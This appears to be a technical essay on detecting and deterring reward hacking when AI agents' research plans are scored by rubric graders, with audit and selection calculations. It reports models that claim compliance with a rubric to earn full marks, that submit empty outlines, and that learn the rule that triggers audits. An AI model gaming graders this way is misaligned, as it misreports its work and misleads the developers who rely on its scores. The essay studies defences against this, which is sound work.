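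One question asked for a derivation in statistical physics. The answer stated that the derivation was complete and that the response was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric's criteria. The grader gave it full marks. A model trained by another method wrote out actual formulas for the same question and scored 0.648.

The researchers then had the same grader mark the flagged answers again, with instructions to give no credit for claims alone and to quote the text that satisfied each criterion. They also removed credit if the quotation didn't appear in the answer or was only a heading. The average score over all answers, flagged or not, fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Nearly all of the drop came from the new grading instructions, and checking the quotations lowered the average by only another 0.02. The grader could detect empty claims, but its original prompt didn't include an instruction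 to look for them.

How often this happens depends on how the model was prepared. In the other training method, the model wrote its own answers and learned from the larger model's probabilities for each next token. The search flagged only 1.7% of that model's answers, and regrading lowered its average from 0.894 to 0.889. The researchers suspect that the imitated answers already contained claims of compliance, which the reward then reinforced. When they no longer told the larger model to maximise its score, the imitating model took another shortcut by writing outlines of answers. One outline advised the reader to provide a quantitative example without giving one, and received all 30 points.

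Demanding quotations is harder for study plans, because a plan consists of promises. "We will assign participants at random in blocks of four" states a design decision, while "we will choose a suitable method of randomisation" leaves the method undecided. The grader should therefore ask for a quotation that contains the decision itself. For a power calculation, that means the assumed effect, the standard deviation and the source of each. A quotation proves only that the text is in the plan, so an agent can still satisfy the grader by inventing pilot data.

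The strict instructions may also deny credit to honest work. The researchers regraded only flagged answers, so these scores can't show how often that happens. A developer can find out by regrading a sample of plans that experts consider good.

### Making criteria stand or fall together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of the decline in the quality of medical answers to rubrics that give separate credit for each criterion and add up the points. An agent can then make up for a missing essential by adding easy extras. The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts a checklist into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical consultation. A group earns credit only if the answer meets all its criteria and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care.

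Suppose a plan meets nine of ten equally weighted criteria but has no control group. Ordinary scoring gives it 0.9. If the criteria are grouped into four on design, three on statistics and three on feasibility, the plan loses all the credit for design and scores 0.6. Adding more detail to the design can't recover that credit.

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions with several versions of the reward. Coverage is the model's score on the usual kind of rubric. Appropriateness is its score on physician-written criteria that were not used in training, such as whether the answer clearly states that the patient needs emergency care.

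| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Criteria scored separately and added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| The same, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| The same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness that ordinary scoring had lost, but the trained model still scored well below the untrained one. Points from different groups still add up, so the agent can gain by adding material. In medicine, ProRubric also did no better than asking the grader for one overall score. It had a clearer advantage in science, where it recovered 7.5 of the 11.2 points that ordinary scoring had lost, while the simpler alternatives recovered at most 3.2.

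Mahmoud and colleagues attributed the decline to what rubrics leave out. Regrouping the same criteria reversed about a third of the decline, so the way points add up partly explains it. Omissions could still explain the rest.

Strict grouping can also leave an agent with too little to learn from. A plan that misses one criterion in each of the three groups would score 0.7 under ordinary scoring but 0 under strict grouping, the same as a plan that meets no criteria. When the researchers put the whole checklist into a single group, all the answers received the same reward in about two thirds of the sets that GRPO compares, so the agent could learn nothing from those sets.

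The most useful part of this work for a developer may be a test that requires no training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the reward changed, in points out of 100. Under ordinary scoring, naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Paraphrasing an answer changed the reward by about one point, so ordinary scoring effectively did not penalise the deletion. Under ProRubric, naming an item without analysing it raised the reward by 2.2 points, and the deletion lowered it by 2.2. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test, which ordinary scoring did not penalise, lowered it by 5.8.

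A developer can test a rubric by deleting the control group from some plans and adding a needless experiment to others. If neither edit lowers the score, the rubric needs repair before any agent trains on it.

### Attacking a rubric before training

Hand-made edits reveal only the loopholes that somebody thinks of. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to search for loopholes. An attacking model writes a response that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. If a separate judge confirms the defect, a third model revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad response now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer finds the valid criteria intact. The cycle runs up to seven times. In a simple example, a rubric about the capital of France checks only that the answer is Paris, so a response that places Paris in Asia gets full marks until the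 rubric is repaired.

Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of responses in which one was known to be better. Rubrics written directly by a language model picked the better response 70.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method and 77.1% for the repaired rubrics. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing out the bad responses. The repaired rubrics were hardly any longer, so the improvement came from better criteria rather than more of them.

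Models trained on the repaired rubrics also did best in 13 of 15 comparisons, and they kept their lead when the evaluation corrected for length and formatting. This is indirect evidence of less reward hacking, because Yang and colleagues did not measure an exploitation rate. For study plans, the method depends on a judge that can recognise the defect. The method should find a rubric that gives full marks to a plan without a control group, but it would probably miss one that accepts an inflated effect size unless the judge can look up the evidence.

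### From answers to study plans

The methods should carry over to plans better than the percentages and onset dates, which come mostly from small models with particular graders. The grader's three kinds of mistake should recur, because they concern how a model compares any text with a criterion. Claims of compliance should recur too. In the tool-documentation example from the section on rubrics, a strong grader gave a plan credit for full automation because the plan said it was fully automated.

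The exploitation rate is likely to be less sensitive for research plans than for medical and scientific answers. On those answers, each panel member agreed with the other two on at least 95% of criteria. Judges of research plans agree much less, especially about whether a plan overlooks a flaw. If three judges each independently notice a fault 95% of the time, all three will reject the undeserved credit 86% of the time. If each notices it only 60% of the time, that falls to 22%, and the exploitation rate will look misleadingly low.

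The developer can measure the panel's sensitivity by inserting known faults into some plans. If the panel unanimously catches 22% of them and never rejects deserved credit, a measured exploitation rate of 10% implies a true rate of about 45%. Counting rejections by a majority of the panel would raise the share of faults caught from 22% to 65%, but also cause more false alarms.

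## Auditing a random share of plans by carrying them out

Graders can only read a plan, and if they all overlook the same flaw, regrading won't reveal it. An execution audit can reveal it, because the developer has someone carry out a random share of the scored plans and then compares each plan's score with how the study went. But if the developer counts a study as having gone well only when its hypothesis turned out to be right, the audit again rewards positive findings.

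### What an audit may score

Registered Reports already have a rule that prevents this. PCI Registered Reports asks authors to specify "outcome-neutral" quality checks, which they design before knowing the results and which don't depend on the main hypotheses. One kind is a positive control, a test that should give a known answer if the method works. The platform's example is a 1993 study that used the Galileo spacecraft to search for signs of life on Earth. If the instruments had found none, a negative result elsewhere would have meant little.

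At Stage 2, reviewers can reject the finished study if a crucial check failed, but not because the evidence is inconclusive. An execution audit can follow the same rule.

| Question for the auditor | Evidence | Related criterion for Registered Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Did the study run within its budget? | Logged hours, computing and money | The methods are feasible |
| Did it reach the promised precision? | The standard error | The sampling plan is sound |
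| Did the control conditions work? | Controls and data checks named in the plan | The data can test the hypothesis |
| Would either result have been informative? | The standard error and the interpretations written in the plan | The plan links each possible outcome to a conclusion |

The auditor can answer the last question without knowing the result. Suppose a study tests a teaching method, and the smallest improvement that matters is 5 points. With a standard error of 1.8, an estimate of zero has a 95% confidence interval from −3.5 to 3.5, which rules out a 5-point improvement. With a standard error of 3, the study fails whatever it found. An estimate of zero would have an interval from −5.9 to 5.9, which rules out neither 5 points nor zero, and the interval around an estimate of 5 points would also include zero.

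To keep the score independent of the findings, the person who runs the study should pass on the logs, the standard error and the control results, but not the main estimate. The controls should not test the hypothesis, even partly. In a study of a new training method, "the standard method reaches its published accuracy" is a proper control, but "the new method lowers the training error" is not.

Chambers and Tzavella also advise reviewers to check that controls have enough statistical power. If a plan has three independent controls with 80% power each, all three will succeed in only 51% of sound studies. With 95% power, the figure is 86%.

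*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) describes a grader for a similar task, in which agents have an hour to reproduce a figure from a published paper. Three of its five ratings would suit an audit: whether the experiment tests what the paper describes, whether the agent used its computing budget well, and whether it acted with integrity. The other two, resemblance to the published figure and support for the paper's claim, make sense when the answer is known. A new plan has no published figure to compare against, and rating results by their support for the plan's claim would reward confirmation.

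### When the threat of an audit is enough

Suppose gaming raises a plan's score by g, the developer audits each plan with probability p, and a plan caught gaming loses F points. Gaming then changes the agent's expected reward by g − pF, so honesty pays better if:

p × F > g

If gaming adds 0.2 to a plan's score and the developer audits 5% of plans, the penalty for gaming has to exceed 4 to deter it, on a scale where a perfect plan scores 1.

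Audits make mistakes, which raises the required penalty. If an audit catches a gamed plan with probability d and wrongly fails an honest one with probability f, the condition becomes:

p × (d − f) × F > g

With d at 80%, f at 10% and a 5% audit rate, the penalty has to exceed 5.7 points. If the developer won't deduct more than 1 point, the audit rate has to be at least 29%. Studies took an average of 103 hours each in the experiment by Si and colleagues, so auditing at that rate would take about 3,000 hours for every 100 plans, compared with 515 hours at a 5% rate.

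Experiments on training language models suggest that a developer can't save this work by auditing rarely and punishing heavily, even though only the product of p and F matters in the formula. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, audited random answers during training, replacing the usual reward with a stronger evaluation and a fine. With the expected fine held constant, raising the audit rate from 2% to 20% improved the trained model's win rate by about 4 percentage points, while rare, severe audits were hardly better than none.

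In GRPO, the training method described earlier, heavy penalties have a limited effect. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* that because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, no answer can fall further below the average than a fixed bound. In a group of eight, this bound is about 2.5 standard deviations, whether the penalty is 4 points or 400.

Suppose seven honest plans score 0.5 and a gamed one scores 0.7. The gamed plan is 2.5 standard deviations above the average if it isn't audited, and 2.5 below if it is audited and given a very large penalty. Training therefore favours gaming unless the developer audits more than half of such plans. If the honest scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, the gamed plan stands out less, but the developer must still audit about 38% of such plans.

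Li and colleagues observed the problem on coding tasks where a model could pass a weak check by supplying its own tests. About 24% of answers were cheats at the start. With random audits of a third of the passing answers, between 36% and 56% were cheats late in training. Cheating fell almost to zero when the researchers first audited the groups with the fewest passing answers, since a cheat gains most when few others in its group pass. However, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports that a correction based on random audits reduced cheating on a simple digit-replacement task, even when the audits covered only a quarter of accepted answers.

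Targeting audits has its own risk, because an agent can learn the rule that selects plans. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, targeted audits were no more efficient per audit than random ones, and slightly more answers than expected fell just below the threshold that triggered an audit. A developer who targets some audits should still choose others at random, because only the random ones are representative of all the plans.

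### Agents that don't anticipate audits

The deterrence condition assumes that the agent knows the audit rate and takes it into account before writing a plan. An agent in training may do neither, and then audits affect it only through penalties it has already received.

A simulation of human research shows how much the benefit of audits can depend on laboratories anticipating them. Barnett, Zardo and Graves (2018), in *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research*, modelled 100 laboratories that compete on their number of papers. Without audits, nearly every run ended in a race to publish careless work. Auditing 1.35% of papers prevented the race in 71% of runs. But when the audited laboratories and their close associates did not respond by making more effort, the race was avoided in only 0.4% of runs, compared with 0.2% without audits. Barnett and colleagues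 had to assume the size of the response, so the simulation can't show that real laboratories would react this way.

A developer can state the audit rate in the agent's prompt and use the belief test of Højmark and colleagues to check whether expecting audits changes the agent's plans.

Audits are useful even if the agent ignores them, because they show where the grader is wrong. Suppose audited plans that promise human evaluation score 0.12 higher, on average, than the finished studies deserve. The developer can deduct 0.12 from every plan that makes this promise, audited or not. Auditing 5% of plans can therefore remove the unearned reward for the promise, even when a 5% chance of a penalty would be too small to offset it.

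The developer can also give the grader the audit records to read. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a model could predict the results of machine-learning experiments with and without records of earlier ones. Across five research settings, the records raised the average rank correlation between predicted and actual results from 0.51 to 0.77. In one setting, 34 records raised the correlation from 0.48 to 0.62. The audit records should include costs, standard errors and failed controls. A grader that learns which hypotheses succeeded may start to favour plans likely to give positive results.

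Rewarding graders for agreeing with each other is a poor substitute for audits, since they could all agree by favouring long plans. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) examines schemes that combine such rewards with spot checks. These schemes need at least as many checks to encourage honest reports as simply comparing the checked reports with the truth.

### How many plans to audit

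A developer can check how far to trust a plan score by calculating its correlation with audited quality. A handful of audits gives only a very imprecise estimate of that correlation. The table shows the 95% confidence interval when the observed correlation is 0.5.

| Audited plans | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.07 to 0.77 |
| 50 | 0.26 to 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.34 to 0.63 |
| 200 | 0.39 to 0.60 |
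| 400 | 0.42 to 0.57 |

About 100 audits are enough to distinguish a moderately useful score from a nearly useless one. Si and colleagues had only 24 AI ideas and 19 human ones. The correlation between overall scores before and after execution was −0.09 for the AI ideas (interval −0.48 to 0.32) and 0.16 for the human ones (−0.32 to 0.57). These figures suggest that reviewers' initial scores predicted the later ones poorly, but the intervals are wide enough that a moderate correlation remains possible.

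Errors in the audit make the correlation look weaker than it is. If only 60% of the variance in audit results reflects the quality of the plans, a true correlation of 0.5 will appear as 0.39. The developer can estimate that percentage by having two people independently carry out the same subset of plans.

Auditing only the best-scoring plans also weakens the correlation between score and quality. A correlation of 0.71 across all plans falls to about 0.38 within the top tenth, because those plans differ so little in score.

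Detecting a change during training is even harder. The developer needs about 220 audits at each of two checkpoints to have 80% power to detect a fall in the correlation from 0.6 to 0.4. Tracking the average gap between score and audited quality takes fewer audits. If that gap widens by half a standard deviation, 64 audits per checkpoint are enough to detect it.

### Separating gaming from selection

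A plan chosen for its high score will usually turn out to be worse than its score, even without any gaming. If quality and grader error are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a plan's expected quality is half its score, as in the first section's example. The expected gap between the top plan's score and its quality grows with the number of plans compared.

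| Plans compared | Expected score of the best-scoring plan | Its expected quality | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

Choosing from 100 plans is still worthwhile, because the winner is 1.8 standard deviations better than an average plan. But a developer who audits only winners will find a gap of 1.8 standard deviations and may blame the agent for it.

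Plans drawn at random from the whole range of scores don't have this gap, because the grader's errors raise some scores and lower others. If their scores are still too high on average, the grader is overrating the agent's plans in general. It may overrate everyone's plans, though, so the developer also needs unoptimised plans for comparison, such as those the model wrote for the same goals before it was trained on plan scores.

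Suppose random audits of both groups give these averages, on the scale used above.

| Plans | Average score | Average audited quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before plan-score training | 0 | 0 |
| After plan-score training | 1.5 | 0.6 |

Training raised the average score by 1.5 points, of which 0.6 came from better quality and 0.9 from reward hacking, whether or not the agent knew what it was doing. If the developer picks the best of 100 plans from the trained agent, that plan has an expected score of 5.0 and an expected quality of 2.4. Selection accounts for 1.8 points of the roughly 2.7-point gap, and reward hacking accounts for 0.9.

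In this example, 60% of the gain in score is undeserved. Wang and colleagues made the same calculation for their models, using stronger reward models instead of audits, and found that 41% to 66% of the gain was undeserved by the end of training.

Repeated audits show when the problem began. If the developer always chooses one plan from 100 and the spread of quality and error doesn't change, the selection gap stays at 1.8. But the average gap for random plans might rise from 0 at the start to 0.1 at step 100 and 0.9 at step 200, which would point to gaming after step 100. The grader and the people or models who carry out the plans must stay the same throughout, since a change in either could look like a change in the agent.

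### The gap between AI and human ideas

The same method helps explain the results of the experiment by Si and colleagues, in which overall scores fell by 1.98 points for AI ideas and 0.63 for human ones. If the human ideas serve as the comparison group, their 0.63-point fall measures how much harsher reviewers are on finished projects than on proposals, and the remaining 1.35 points of the AI ideas' fall are specific to those ideas.

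Reward hacking can't explain the remainder, because the system wasn't trained on plan scores. The researchers also assigned the ideas at random, so the remainder didn't come from carrying out only the reviewers' favourites.

Selection could still have occurred earlier, because a system can generate many ideas and keep those that a model judge ranks highest. If the human reviewers make some of the same errors as the judge, they will overrate those ideas too. Suppose the reviewers share errors that account for half the variance of the judge's error. By the calculation above, the idea that the judge ranks highest out of 100 has an expected quality of 1.8, and reviewers will overrate it by about 0.9. A person who writes an idea on the spot has far fewer candidates to choose from.

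To measure this effect, someone would have to carry out a random sample of the rejected ideas too. Developers need such a baseline before they blame training for a fall in scores. If ideas from an agent trained on plan scores lost 2.5 points in the same kind of experiment, that would be only about 0.5 points more than the untrained system's ideas lost.

### When the audit is wrong

A good plan can fail because the person or model carrying it out does the work badly. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026), two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3, implemented the same 66 ideas for small machine-learning tasks. The results were nearly the same for 58 of the ideas. Some of the other eight were vague, so the models ran different experiments. For others, one implementation failed, for example because the model set its own time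 limit and stopped before training finished.

Longer studies leave more room for such failures. The agent that Falck and colleagues trained to reproduce figures did better than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of machine-learning tasks, given the same papers and time limit. The choice of executor can therefore change an audit's result.

A developer can estimate how often an executor wrongly fails good plans by adding plans from successfully completed studies to the queue. If that rate is 20%, rejecting a plan only when two independent executors fail it lowers the rate to 4%. The share of bad plans caught also drops, say from 90% to 81%. Two copies of one model are not independent, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

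Auditing only the plans that are quick to carry out can bias the sample. Suppose 80 of 100 plans take 10 hours each and the other 20 take 200 hours each. A developer with 480 hours could audit 48 of the quick plans, but would learn nothing about the slow ones. If the agent gamed 10% of the quick plans and 60% of the slow ones, the true rate is 20%, but the developer would estimate 10%. Training could also teach the agent to write slow plans, since they escape the audit.

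The developer can audit expensive plans less often, as long as every plan's chance of being audited is known and above zero. If 10% of cheap plans and 5% of expensive ones are audited, each audited cheap plan represents 10 plans and each audited expensive plan represents 20. Weighting the results by these numbers corrects the average for the different audit rates, although an estimate based on one or two expensive plans is very uncertain.

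Such weights are safer for measurement than for training. When Li and colleagues used them in the training reward for an arithmetic task, the models were 6 to 12 percentage points less accurate on new problems than models trained with targeted audits.

### Predicting results instead

Because carrying out plans is expensive, researchers have tried to predict how ideas will turn out. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of published ideas to predict which idea in each pair would perform better, and gave it a tool for finding related papers. The system picked the better idea in 77% of 1,585 newer pairs, while models without this training did no better than chance. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains much smaller models to make the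 same kind of prediction, so that researchers can shortlist ideas before running them.

The comparison with people is less certain. On 45 pairs about language processing, Wen and colleagues' system was right 64.4% of the time, while the majority vote of five experts was right 48.9% of the time. With so few pairs, that difference is only about 1.5 standard errors, treating the two sets of answers as independent. The system was also right on 63.6% of 33 pairs from unpublished projects, but the confidence interval runs from 47% to 78%, so this could be luck.

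Bansal and colleagues tested newer models without special training. They gave the models a working program and a proposed change, and asked them to predict the new score. The test covered 269 ideas on eight tasks.

| Model | Variance explained (R²) | Correct direction | Expected gain from its top choice, compared with the best idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 64% |
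| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 62% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 42% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 36% |

The last column is the square root of R² and assumes normal distributions like those in the selection example. In that example, the score explained half the variance in quality, and the chosen plan had 71% of the quality of the best of the 100.

Accuracy varied by task, with R² for Claude Opus 5.5 ranging from 0.39 on identifying dog breeds to 0.94 on classifying toxic comments. The researchers had also asked for half the ideas to be intended to make the score worse. Spotting those may be easier than ranking ideas that were all meant to help, which is what a developer usually needs to do.

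These systems predict which method will perform well, so a developer who scored plans by these predictions would again reward positive findings. The predictions are better used as the prior when calculating expected information.

An agent trained on the predictions could also exploit their biases. Wen and colleagues used a language model to propose features that might mislead their system, then split the test pairs by whether the winning idea had more of each feature. The system's accuracy averaged 81.3% when the winning idea had more of the feature and 68.5% when it didn't. Among other biases, the system tended to favour more specialised ideas.

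A developer could train a similar model to predict audit results, such as cost overruns and failed controls. None of these studies tested that, but even a moderately accurate model would save work if audits continued alongside it. Suppose the model explains half the variance in audited quality. The developer applies it to 1,000 plans, carries out 50 of them chosen at random, and uses those 50 to correct the model's average error. The estimate of average quality is then about as precise as one from 95 audits without the model. If the model explains only 13% of the variance, the estimate is about as precise as one from 57 audits.
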